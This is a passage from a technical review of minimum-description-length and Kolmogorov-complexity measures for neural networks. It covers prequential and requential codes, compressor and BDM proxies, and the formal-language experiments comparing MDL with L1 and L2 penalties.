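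Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, varying depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. The correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap (the difference between test and training performance) was above 0.9 on both data sets. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which can't be a limit on any length. The condition failed for these networks because they had barely learned the training set.

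Some of this correlation follows from how the prequential length is defined. Each network encodes a block of labels it has not trained on, so the length is a sum of losses on unseen data. Subtracting the training loss gives something very like the generalisation gap. The regret is useful because it needs no separate test set.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on test error from the regret, but it doesn't rule out any error rate. Their code has to state which examples were in the training set, and the number of bits this takes is the logarithm of the number of possible splits into training and test examples. If a network is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, the chance that a random split produces this result is one divided by the number of splits. The bits added to state the split are just enough to keep the bound from ruling this case out.

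Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss instead of the training loss. Their measure, excess description length, is the prequential length minus n times the final network's average loss on test examples. It differs from the regret when a network memorises. Suppose the network memorises 10,000 coin-toss labels. Sending them takes about 10,000 bits and the final training loss is zero, so the regret is about 10,000 bits. New coin tosses still take at least one bit each, so the excess description length is about zero or negative.

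Donoway and colleagues prove that the average is never negative if no training step is expected to worsen performance on new data. Training for too long can break this condition. They designed the measure for fine-tuning, to distinguish drawing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. Both networks start from the pretrained model, so the measure counts only new information. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss any setting of the weights could achieve, which is usually unknown. The excess version is also a measurement, but it can be computed from just the training log and a test set.

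### Leaving out the randomness in the data

Prequential codes become very long for text and images because they encode the exact training data, including its unpredictable parts. In one comparison by Qiu and colleagues, which used networks of 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. Subtracting the final loss removes most of the randomness, but Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* why the result is not rigorous. Both lengths are upper bounds on the corresponding Kolmogorov complexities, but their difference need not be an upper bound on the difference between those complexities. The subtraction also relies on the identity for joint descriptions, which can fail under a time limit.

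Requential coding, the method from Qiu and colleagues that gave the tightest generalisation bounds, avoids the subtraction. Alice and Bob share a student network and a random seed. At each step the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches, which both can reproduce. Alice also has a teacher network, trained on real data. She selects a batch so that her selections follow the teacher's distribution, and sends Bob its number. Both then train the student on that batch. If the student and teacher agree, she can take the first batch and send almost nothing. Otherwise the number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. Bob ends up with the trained student without ever receiving the real data.

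The code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. At equal loss, larger networks had shorter codes, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions also had shorter codes at equal loss. Counting stored weights would have reversed this ranking. Qiu and colleagues caution that the larger networks also had more computing power for compressing and decompressing, which may explain part of the advantage.

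The code describes the student, not the teacher, so for a network trained in the ordinary way it gives the length of an imitation of that network. The length also never shrinks, so if the student learns something early and later forgets it, those bits stay in the total. One can measure the length by sampling directly from the teacher and adding up the KL divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of normal training. Producing the message itself would take time exponential in the KL divergence at each step. Like the prequential length, the total depends on a whole training run, so Qiu and colleagues use it as a measurement.

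Finzi and colleagues use these codes to estimate how much structure a data set contains. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data given the program. This sum is the penalised objective at lambda = 1, with a time limit added. They call the chosen program's length the epiplexity of the data, and the expected length of the data given that program its time-bounded entropy. Output from a secure pseudorandom generator has a small K^t, but it has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, because no fast model can make use of the generator without the seed.

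Since nobody can search all programs, Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks of different sizes and measure the program's length by either the area under the loss curve or the requential length. The area is typically several times larger, but the two estimates rank data sets similarly. The requential length takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. In one experiment, language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates by a fixed rule. With a rule that produces repeating patterns, the models learned quickly and both quantities were low. With a more complex rule, the loss kept falling throughout training and the epiplexity was high.

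A third rule, rule 30, gave the maximum entropy and no epiplexity because the models learned nothing. But all three rules have very short programs, and each program can generate its whole data set from the starting rows. The Kolmogorov complexity of the outputs given the inputs is therefore tiny in every case. Prequential and requential codes miss the regularity in rule 30 because their lengths depend on what gradient descent can learn.

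## Can file compressors and tables of small programs stand in for it?

Gzip and similar programs shorten any file with enough repeats, so the size of a compressed file is a computable proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. Another proxy comes from looking up small pieces of the file in a table, which researchers built by running trillions of tiny programs and counting what they printed. Neither proxy reliably tracks the complexity of the function a network computes. A 2020 experiment used such a table in a training penalty, but the penalty worked just as well after every entry was replaced with the same number.

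### Weights, outputs and functions

A file compressor works on a string, such as a network's weights or its outputs on some list of inputs. The ideal penalty, K(f), can differ greatly from the complexity of either string.

Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 random bits and a network simply copies the first bit. The function has a very short program, but its outputs on 1,000 inputs are 1,000 random bits, which no compressor can shorten without the inputs. We can also make the weights as complex as we like without changing the function, by adding hidden units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Now suppose a second network outputs 0 on those 1,000 inputs and a patternless mixture of 0s and 1s on the million or so other possible inputs. Its outputs on the 1,000 inputs compress to almost nothing, although its function takes about a million bits to describe.

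If the inputs and the architecture are known, the three quantities have a fixed order. A program for the function also produces the outputs, and the weights specify the function. Up to a constant, then,

K(outputs given inputs) ≤ K(f) ≤ K(weights).

A penalty on the weights can therefore be too large for a simple function, and one on the outputs can be too small when the function is complex.

### What a file compressor can see

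Gzip uses a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in the 1970s. It reads a file from start to finish and replaces text that appeared recently with a pointer to the earlier copy. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) compares several complexity scores, including two from the same family, LZ76 and LZ78. LZ76 cuts a string of n bits into pieces, each made of the longest match with earlier text plus one new bit, and multiplies the number of pieces by log₂ n. Two hundred 0s make two pieces, a single 0 and then all the rest, for a score of about 15 bits. Alternating 0s and 1s make three pieces and score 23. In LZ78, each piece can only extend an earlier piece by one bit, so the 200 zeros become 0, 00, 000 and so on. That makes 20 pieces at log₂ 20 bits each, for a score of 86.

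A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program for the original file, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. But gzip mostly finds repeats. Short programs can produce the binary digits of pi or the output of a pseudorandom generator, yet gzip can't noticeably shorten either. In Schmidhuber's task with the weights 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, a file that stores each weight as one byte contains no repeats for gzip to find.

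These scores are also sensitive to small changes. Erturk and colleagues sampled 200-bit strings evenly across the range of complexity and flipped one bit in each. The score changed by an average of 36 bits for LZ78 and 7.8 bits for LZ76. For random strings, which are nearly all complex, the average was only 3 bits for both. A penalty that used such a score could jump when a single weight changed sign, and the largest jumps would tend to occur for the simple networks it was meant to favour.

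### A table of small programs

The coding theorem method (CTM) is meant to detect short rules that don't produce repeats. It relies on Levin's theorem that K(x) equals −log₂ m(x), up to a constant, where m(x) is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses prints x. A string that random programs often print must therefore have a short program.

The method replaces the universal machine with every Turing machine of some small size. Researchers run each machine on a blank tape and record what it prints if it halts. If a fraction D(x) of the halting machines print x, the estimated complexity of x is −log₂ D(x). A string printed by one in a million halting machines scores about 20.

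There are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines with n states and two symbols, or 11 billion for four states, 27 trillion for five and 95 quadrillion for six. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues note in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) that six states already require sampling. The main tables come from five-state machines and cover only small objects, such as strings of up to 12 bits. The limit for square blocks is 4 by 4 bits.

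The constant in Levin's theorem is a problem for objects this small, because it could be larger than the differences in their complexity. Flood, Viñas and Liò (2020), in *Investigating Estimated Kolmogorov Complexity as a Means of Regularization for Link Prediction*, report table values from about 22 to 36 for 4 by 4 blocks, though listing such a block takes only 16 bits. The values may still rank blocks sensibly. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016), by the method's developers, argues that the results have stayed stable across different types of machine. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't make the values usable as lengths in a two-part code.

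### Adding up the blocks

The same 2016 paper introduced the block decomposition method (BDM), which extends the table to larger objects. It cuts the object into blocks and calculates

BDM = the sum, over all distinct blocks, of (table value + log₂ of the number of copies).

A 16 by 16 matrix of binary weights contains sixteen 4 by 4 blocks. Suppose the table gives 22 for a blank block and 36 for an irregular one.

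| Blocks in the matrix | Calculation | BDM |
|---|---|---|
| 16 blank | 22 + 4 | 26 |
| 8 blank, 8 copies of one irregular block | (22 + 3) + (36 + 3) | 64 |
| 8 blank, 4 copies of an irregular block, 4 of its negative | (22 + 3) + (36 + 2) + (36 + 2) | 101 |
| 16 different irregular blocks | 16 × 36 | 576 |

Listing the whole matrix takes 256 bits, less than half the score in the last row. The usual MDL setting of lambda = 1 therefore has no special meaning for a BDM penalty, and the penalty strength has to be tuned. In the third row, a program could produce the negative by flipping every bit of the first irregular block, but BDM adds the full table value for both blocks.

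Cutting at fixed positions can also hide ordinary repeats. If a 13-bit pattern is repeated to fill 200 bits, successive 12-bit blocks start at different points in the pattern, so 13 of the 16 complete blocks are distinct. LZ76 detects this repetition easily. Erturk and colleagues found many more strings that LZ76 rates as simple and BDM as complex than the other way round. They also found unexplained oscillations in the number of strings at each BDM score, which they think most likely come from the fixed cuts.

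### Penalties in training

Flood and colleagues penalised the BDM of a network's outputs. Their networks learned to predict missing links in a graph, such as citations between papers, and produced a matrix with a probability for every possible link. BDM jumps whenever a link appears or disappears, so it has no useful gradient. But if we draw a random graph from the probabilities, its expected BDM varies smoothly with them. The derivative with respect to one link's probability is

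expected BDM with the link − expected BDM without it.

They estimated this from a single random graph at each step and added the expected BDM to the loss, multiplied by a penalty strength.

They trained on 80% of the links in each of five graphs and tested on half of the rest, with ten runs per setting. In a control version of the penalty, they replaced every table value with the table's average, so the score depended only on the number of distinct blocks and how often each appeared. For one of their two network designs, the table below shows the chance, in percent, that the network gives a true link a higher probability than a false one.

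| Graph | No penalty | BDM penalty | BDM with a constant table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on chameleons | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Chicago roads | 76.4 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Scientific citations | 81.9 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Protein interactions | 71.5 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Books on US politics | 83.7 | 88.9 | 88.0 |

The constant table did about as well as the real one, even though Flood and colleagues had tuned the penalty strength for the real one. They conclude that the benefit came from the rule for counting blocks, which resembles classical entropy, and probably not from any estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. They suggest that the constant in Levin's theorem may be too large, or that the range of table values may be too narrow to matter.

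A BDM penalty could also apply to the weights. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (Tran, 2026) lists BDM as the counterpart of weight decay for networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. The paper's main experiments test a different method, which looks for weights whose loss stays low no matter which few of them flip.

*Network-to-Network Regularization* (Ghosh and Motani, 2021) penalises the function f with a measure called Kolmogorov growth. If a description of f contains adjustable parameters, varying them gives a family of functions, which can label the m training inputs in N different ways. The Kolmogorov growth of f is the smallest value of (ln N)/m over all descriptions whose family could fit any training set of that size from the same source. Without this condition, the growth would always be zero, because the family could contain only f, which makes N equal to 1. With two possible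 labels, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √(2 × growth) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The first square root is below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, only if the growth is below 0.125. Ghosh and Motani conjecture that no algorithm can compute the growth exactly, but they show that it is low if a smaller network can closely imitate the large one. Their penalty is therefore the squared difference between the two networks' output scores on the training inputs. They train the smaller network alongside the large one to match its scores. In a two-level version, the smaller network also has to stay close to an even smaller one.

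With all of the CIFAR-100 training data, the two-level penalty raised accuracy from 76.3% with an L2 penalty alone to 76.8%. With only 2,000 examples, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.8%. The penalty helped more when the labels had 50% random noise. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 98.3% on MNIST and from 48.7% to 54.8% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.0%, but a loss designed for noisy labels reached 83.9%.

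These gains don't show that programs became shorter, because a small network can have arbitrary weights and a function with a short program may need a large network. The results also depend on which small network is used. In a test with noisy labels and digits at random positions, Ghosh and Motani used a small network designed to be largely insensitive to position, and test error was 27% lower than with other baselines. The choice of small network thus favors some functions over others, much as the choice of reference machine does.

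### Measurements without a penalty

Two other studies tracked complexity scores during training but did not add them to the loss. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) compared BDM with Shannon entropy, which here is the average number of bits per block under a code matched to how often each block occurs. They trained networks with binary weights on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. They used five network sizes and trained each size 200 times, on different samples of 25,000 images. They computed both scores from the same 4 by 4 blocks of weights.

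BDM followed the training loss more closely than entropy did at every network size. In the smallest networks, its correlation with the loss was between 0.72 and 0.81 (a 95% confidence interval), compared with 0.45 to 0.53 for entropy. In the largest, which had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, the correlation was 0.91 for BDM and 0.85 to 0.87 for entropy. The gap narrowed as the networks grew, as one would expect if BDM approaches entropy on larger objects.

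With random inputs and labels, the correlation was 0.72 to 0.77 for BDM and 0.76 to 0.80 for entropy. Sakabe and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that BDM responds to real structure in the data. But BDM's correlation was still high on random data, which can only be memorised, so a falling score doesn't distinguish learning a rule from memorising. Also, any two quantities that fall steadily during training will correlate.

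Most networks don't have binary weights, and keeping only the signs discards much of their information. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) extends BDM to ordinary weights with a method called QuBD. QuBD rounds each weight, typically to 8 bits, and separates the bits into arrays, one with the first bit of every weight, one with the second, and so on. It then adds up the BDM scores of the arrays and divides the total by the score of a random object of the same size.

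They trained four fully connected networks, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, on increasing numbers of images of clothing. As test accuracy rose with more data, the QuBD score fell, reaching about 5% of its value before training in the largest network. Neither BDM on the signs of the weights nor the gzipped size of the weight file showed a meaningful relationship with learning. But the size of the drop in the QuBD score varied a great deal. In a separate comparison of ordinary training with training that simulates rounding, the scores remained at 95.5% and 96.4% of the random value.

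The QuBD score also rose when a network began to overfit. In another experiment, a network learning arithmetic with remainders fitted its training examples within a few epochs (passes through the data) but took about 1,000 epochs to solve new ones. The score stayed high until the network could solve new examples, then fell. This is better evidence than a correlation with training loss, because the training error had been zero for most of that time.

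In 100 pretrained networks, the first bits of the weights had lower scores than random bits, while the last bits looked random. Accordingly, five image classifiers lost little accuracy until rounding reduced their weights to between 4 and 6 bits. QuBD treats the layers of bits as independent, so it can count a shared pattern several times.

### When the table runs out

There are only 65,536 different 4 by 4 binary blocks. Once a matrix contains all of them, the sum of their table values is fixed, and only the numbers of copies can change the score. In the QuBD paper, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues calculate that a matrix of b random blocks contains on average a fraction 1 − e^(−b/65,536) of the possible ones. That fraction reaches 95% at about 200,000 blocks, or 3.1 million weights, far fewer than current language models have.

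Splitting weights into layers of bits delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because each layer uses the same finite table. In one test, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues shuffled an ordered list of a million symbols with eight possible values. The QuBD score rose more than the scores from the signs alone or from a single long string of bits, so it still reflected some of the lost order.

BDM's developers acknowledge the limitation. The 2016 paper described BDM as a hybrid that measures entropy over long distances and algorithmic complexity only locally, and said that precision falls with size unless someone extends the table. The 2025 study used reduced images partly to avoid sizes at which BDM approximates entropy. In their 2026 paper, Sakabe and colleagues say that for large objects, the difference between BDM and block entropy becomes negligible relative to the number of blocks.

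Sakabe and colleagues propose a solution, BDM 2.0, which describes some blocks in terms of others. In the third row of the 16 by 16 example, the negative block would then add only the length of an instruction to flip the bits. The method can also reuse the programs that generate blocks, since these may be nearly identical even when their outputs look unrelated. But finding the best set of blocks to reuse is NP-hard, and the method must also estimate how complex one block is given another, which takes a lot of computation. The paper outlines how to build BDM 2.0 but doesn't provide a finished implementation, so the objection still applies to the BDM scores in these experiments.

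### Lower scores without simpler models

A BDM score depends on which blocks appear and how many times, but not on their order. Suppose a matrix of 16 million binary weights consists of a million blocks, half of one kind and half of another. Even if both table values are 36, the score is only 36 + 36 + 2 × 18.9, or about 110. But the blocks can be arranged in nearly 2^1,000,000 orders, so the order alone can store almost a million bits. A network that used those bits to store memorised labels would be a lookup table, yet it would still score about 110. Training might never find such an arrangement, but the penalty would not discourage it.

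A valid code has to include the order. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks whose weights are all built from k shared blocks, or motifs. Its upper bound on the description length is the bits for the motifs plus log₂ k bits, rounded up, for each position. For the matrix above, the bound is 32 + 1,000,000 bits.

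Mosaic-of-Motifs constrains the weights rather than adding a penalty to the loss. It reduced the upper bound for a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 to about a third of the length of the full weight list, and accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 86.6% without the constraint. In a fully connected network, the BDM score fell after training to as little as about half its value at random initialisation. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues believe the constrained networks compute functions comparable to those of unconstrained ones, using different weights. The weights can thus become easier to describe while the function stays about as complex.

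Even reordering the hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged, can lower a BDM score, because it moves rows and columns of the weight matrices and so changes the blocks being scored. A network can also store information in parts of the weights that the score doesn't cover, such as their sizes if the score uses only the signs, or the later bits if it uses only the first 8.

A penalty on outputs has a similar weakness, because a complex function can produce a simple list of outputs on the inputs that the penalty covers. Ghosh and Motani's penalty compares a large network with a small one only on the training inputs, so the large network can match the small one there and still compute something far more complicated on other inputs.

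## Does an MDL penalty find the right rule where standard penalties fail?

In experiments on small artificial languages between 2021 and 2025, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla, Roni Katzir and colleagues found that an MDL penalty usually favoured networks that computed the right rule or came close to it. L1 and L2 penalties, which increase with the size of the weights, often favoured networks that computed the wrong rule. The researchers knew the right rule for each language in advance, so they could check whether the network with the best score computed it.

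### Languages with exact rules

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ contains strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Dyck-1 contains balanced brackets, such as (()()). Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so ([]) belongs to it but ([)] doesn't. A network needs only a counter for the first two languages. For Dyck-2 it needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, because the most recent unclosed bracket determines which kind can be closed next.

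The network reads a string one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. In the training data for aⁿbⁿ, another a follows each a with probability 0.7. A correct network therefore predicts a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3 until the first b appears. After that, it predicts b with certainty until there are as many b's as a's, and then predicts the end of the string. The lowest possible average loss is 2.94 bits per string.

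### Weights written as fractions

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a network as a list of units. Each entry gives the unit's activation function (the function it applies to the sum of its inputs), its bias and its outgoing connections. Each connection has a target, a weight and one bit for whether the signal arrives immediately or at the next time step. Delayed connections make the network recurrent and give it a memory. The researchers chose by hand how many bits each activation function adds to the description, from 0 for a linear unit to 8 for a step function.

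The code writes each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. The numerator and denominator use the self-delimiting code described earlier, which takes 2k + 1 bits for k binary digits. The weight 1/10 takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 bits. The smaller weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000 and takes 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 bits. L1 and L2 penalties rank these weights in the opposite order. The L1 penalty is about 4.5 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.02234, and the L2 penalty is about 20 times as large.

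Because this code length changes in jumps, gradient descent can't minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only each network's total code length. It starts with random networks, repeatedly compares two of them, deletes the one with the longer total code length and replaces it with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation can add or remove a unit or connection, change an activation function, or alter a numerator or denominator. With 250 populations of 500 networks and 25,000 generations, one run evaluates about three billion candidates.

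### What the search found from random starts

For aⁿbⁿ, Lan and colleagues gave the search 500 strings, none with more than 22 a's. The search found a network with a single hidden unit, which adds 2 for each a and subtracts 1 at every step, so it counts up during the a's and down during the b's. The network was right about every predictable symbol for the next 1,000 values of n. It is small enough to trace by hand, and Lan and colleagues proved that its probabilities are correct for every n, to within one part in a million.

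They also proved results, some weaker, for the networks found in five other tasks. One network learned binary addition from 400 pairs of numbers up to 20 and provably adds any two whole numbers. Another handles strings of the form aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ with one counter, although the rule seems to need two. It counts every symbol that isn't a c, so it doesn't need the extra bits to describe a second counter.

For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent, with and without L1 and L2 penalties. None reached perfect accuracy on the test sets. The best score on aⁿbⁿ was 99.8%, but a network that never predicted the end of a string would score about the same, because each test string has only one ending and, on average, over 500 b's.

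This comparison changes the penalty, the search method and the permitted networks all at once, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in results. For Dyck-2, the search also missed a correct network that scored better on the objective than anything it found. Lan and colleagues built this network, a stack made from 23 units, by hand. With 20,000 training strings, its total code length was 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network from the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may work only when it is complete, so the intermediate steps bring no improvement for evolution to build on.

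### A fixed design trained by gradient descent

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, dropped the search and compared penalties on a single design, the LSTM, a standard recurrent network that controls its memory with gates. They set the weights of one LSTM by hand so that it handles aⁿbⁿ for every n. They then trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent, varying the penalty, the amount of data and other settings. The best of these, selected using validation strings up to n = 71, was correct up to n = 72 but began to accept strings with one b missing at n = 73.

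The hand-built network and the best trained one have almost identical training losses, about 0.358 per symbol, so their ranking depends on the penalty. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest total near the hand-built network was 250, compared with 17 near the trained one. With L2, the totals were 37,200 and 42. With MDL, the hand-built network ranked first, with a total of 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one.

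Part of this contrast comes from how Lan and colleagues built the correct network. Its gates must be almost fully open or shut, which requires large weights. Many of the weights are 127, a number they chose partly because its encoding is slightly shorter than that of 128. The MDL penalty for a weight of 127 is 19 bits, while the L2 penalty is 127², or 16,129. With the loss averaged over symbols, even the weakest penalty strength they tried, 0.1, made the L1 penalty on the hand-built network about 700 times its loss. A weaker penalty, or a correct network with smaller weights, would have made the comparison closer.

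Lan and colleagues also moved the weights away from the hand-built network in two random directions and found that the MDL score was lowest at the starting point. This is weak evidence, because almost any network with whole-number weights would pass this test. A step in a random direction turns those weights into long fractions, whether or not the network is correct.

### Starting from a correct network

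Abudy's master's thesis, *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), turned this kind of comparison into a general test of an objective. A search using the objective starts from a correct network, and the experimenter checks whether the search keeps that network, improves on it or replaces it with a worse one. The thesis covers experiments that Abudy published earlier in 2025 with Well, Chemla, Katzir and Lan in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*.

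Abudy used six tasks. Four were aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. The fifth was nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and the sixth was a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each task had 500 training strings and a test set of every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability.

In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm could change both the weights and the structure of the networks. Without a penalty, the networks could grow to about three times the length of the correct one. Each entry below gives the selected network's length in bits and the percentage by which its test loss exceeded the theoretical minimum. The entries come from a single random seed.

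| Task | Correct network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, limited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
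| English fragment | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

MDL came closest to the minimum on every task. On Dyck-1 it kept the network's length at 113 bits, while L1 and L2 moved to networks several times longer. Those networks fitted the training strings about 4% better than the true probabilities do, so they had learned chance patterns in the sample. The negative figure for nested sums is an artifact of the test set, which leaves out long strings. A network can therefore beat the theoretical minimum by giving the shorter ones slightly too much probability.

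It is unsurprising that MDL left the length unchanged on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, because the correct networks for these tasks came from earlier searches that minimised the same MDL score. The other three tasks are a fairer test because people designed their correct networks. MDL replaced all three with networks about half as long, and on Dyck-2 and the English fragment its test losses stayed much closer to the minimum than those of L1 and L2.

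A stronger L1 or L2 penalty would not have helped on aⁿbⁿ. The network selected with L1 has a lower training loss than the correct network and a smaller sum of absolute weights (5.46 compared with 7.00), so it scores better at every penalty strength. The same is true of the network selected with L2, whose sum of squared weights is 2.92, compared with 15 for the correct one. The case against L1 is weaker on Dyck-1. The network selected there has a training loss 56 bits lower than the correct network's, but its absolute weights add up to 25.6 instead of 7.0, so a penalty strength above about 3 would have ranked the correct network ahead of it. MDL needs no such tuning, since both of its terms are in bits and the standard strength is 1.

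### When MDL prefers the wrong network

On Dyck-2, training with MDL replaced a correct stack with a smaller network that doesn't match the true probabilities. This time the error came from the objective rather than the search, because the smaller network and its encoding of the training strings take 2,457 bits in total, compared with 2,701 for the hand-built stack. The smaller network's description is 252 bits shorter, while its encoding of the 500 strings is only about 9 bits longer. At that rate, the stack would have the shorter total code after roughly 14,000 strings, which fits the 2021 experiment, where it had the shorter code with 20,000. Grünwald's account of MDL as a strategy for limited data predicts this behaviour, but someone who needs the exact rule would still get the wrong one.

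On the English fragment, the MDL network made a different error. It fitted the training sentences slightly better than the correct network did, at less than half the length, but it gave at least one legal test sentence a probability of zero. The loss on such a sentence is infinite, so a single one in the training data would have ruled the network out. Abudy replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰, which limits the loss to about 33 bits per symbol and produces the 2.0% in the table.

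A very small gap doesn't establish that a network has learned the rule. The L1 network for aⁿbⁿ was 0.2% above the minimum, but it also assigned a probability of zero to a legal string. Strings with n above 50 have a combined probability of about two in a hundred million, so a network that miscounts only beyond 50 would score almost perfectly. The Dyck test strings have at most 10 symbols, so they don't show whether a network handles longer strings. The proofs from 2021 are stronger evidence of a correct rule than any of these percentages.

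### Changing only the weights

In Abudy's second experiment, the genetic algorithm could change weights and biases but not the structure. On aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, every method stayed within 0.2% of the minimum, even with no penalty. On Dyck-1, the gaps for L1 and L2 fell to 1.1% and 1.2%. The poor results in the first experiment therefore came mostly from changes to the structure, which L1 and L2 don't penalize directly. The penalties still differed on the harder tasks. On the English fragment, MDL was 0.8% above the minimum, L1 12.7% and L2 39.3%. MDL also kept the Dyck-2 stack when the algorithm could not remove units, and shortened its description from 579 to 490 bits without any loss of accuracy.

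The third experiment used gradient descent, again starting from correct networks. Only three tasks had correct networks with suitable activation functions, and the experiment excluded MDL because MDL has no usable gradient.

| Task | Gap at the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

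L1 and L2 penalties pulled the networks away from correct solutions, and training without a penalty did the least harm. When a network was trained on aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the code length of its weights rose from 274 to 5,524 bits, but the sum of their absolute values rose only from 56.9 to 57.9. Nearly all the new bits describe later digits of the weights, which hardly affect the function the network computes. The code length would have risen much less if the code had rounded each weight to the precision it needs.

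Abudy argues that gradient descent can't correct a flawed objective, and that networks trained this way may generalise only because training stops short of the minimum. The experiment supports the first claim for L1 and L2 on three small tasks. It provides no evidence that MDL would keep a network at its solution under gradient descent. It also doesn't settle whether weight norms are a poor measure of complexity in general, since Musat gives a theoretical case for them, discussed later.

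### From preferring a rule to finding it

Starting from the correct network removes the hardest part of learning, which is finding it. An objective that ranks a worse network above the correct one is unsuitable however good the search is, but even an objective that favors the correct network may be useless if no search can reach it. The 2021 runs from random starts show that a genetic algorithm can reach the correct network when the task needs only a counter. The search already failed on Dyck-2, which needs more than a counter.

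These searches also take a lot of computation for the size of the networks. Abudy's correct networks all have fewer than 30 units, but each genetic run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours. The gradient-descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer. Abudy expects MDL to help Transformers too, but did not test it on them. Abudy proposes either faster hardware for searches without gradients or smooth approximations to the code length.

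Shaw and colleagues took the second approach, using a differentiable objective for Transformers. This objective also favours a simple solution that generalises well, but standard optimisers fail to find that solution from a random initialisation.

Other researchers have used gradient descent to learn exact rules by restricting the network and giving it more guidance. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) trains differentiable versions of finite-state machines on arithmetic, supervising their intermediate steps, and reports that they generalise to much longer problems. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) adds a fixed procedure that extracts a discrete model from the trained network, then verifies that this model exactly matches the target algorithm. That check requires knowing the algorithm beforehand, while the MDL searches that began with random networks used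 only examples.

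## Can gradient descent minimise an objective that approaches Kolmogorov complexity?

Gradient descent can train on such an objective, but in the experiments so far it has stopped far from the minimum. Shaw and colleagues proved that Transformers have a smooth description-length objective that, as the networks grow, can compress data as well as any two-part code, up to a constant. On a task with a known solution of about 870 bits, training from random weights ended at 2.8 million bits. A puzzle solver called CompressARC learns useful solutions by gradient descent on a related objective that leaves out the length of the network's weights.

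### Codes that no other code beats by more than a constant

The practical codes for weights described earlier each miss some regularities. Shaw and colleagues looked for a code that misses none. They call a two-part code universal if, for every other two-part code, there is a constant c such that

shortest message in the universal code ≤ shortest message in the other code + c

for every data set. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. Such a code exists, because Alice can send her model as a program for the reference machine. Up to a constant, the shortest message is then

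the minimum over all computable functions f of K(f) + L(data given f),

which is the penalised objective at lambda = 1 with the ideal penalty.

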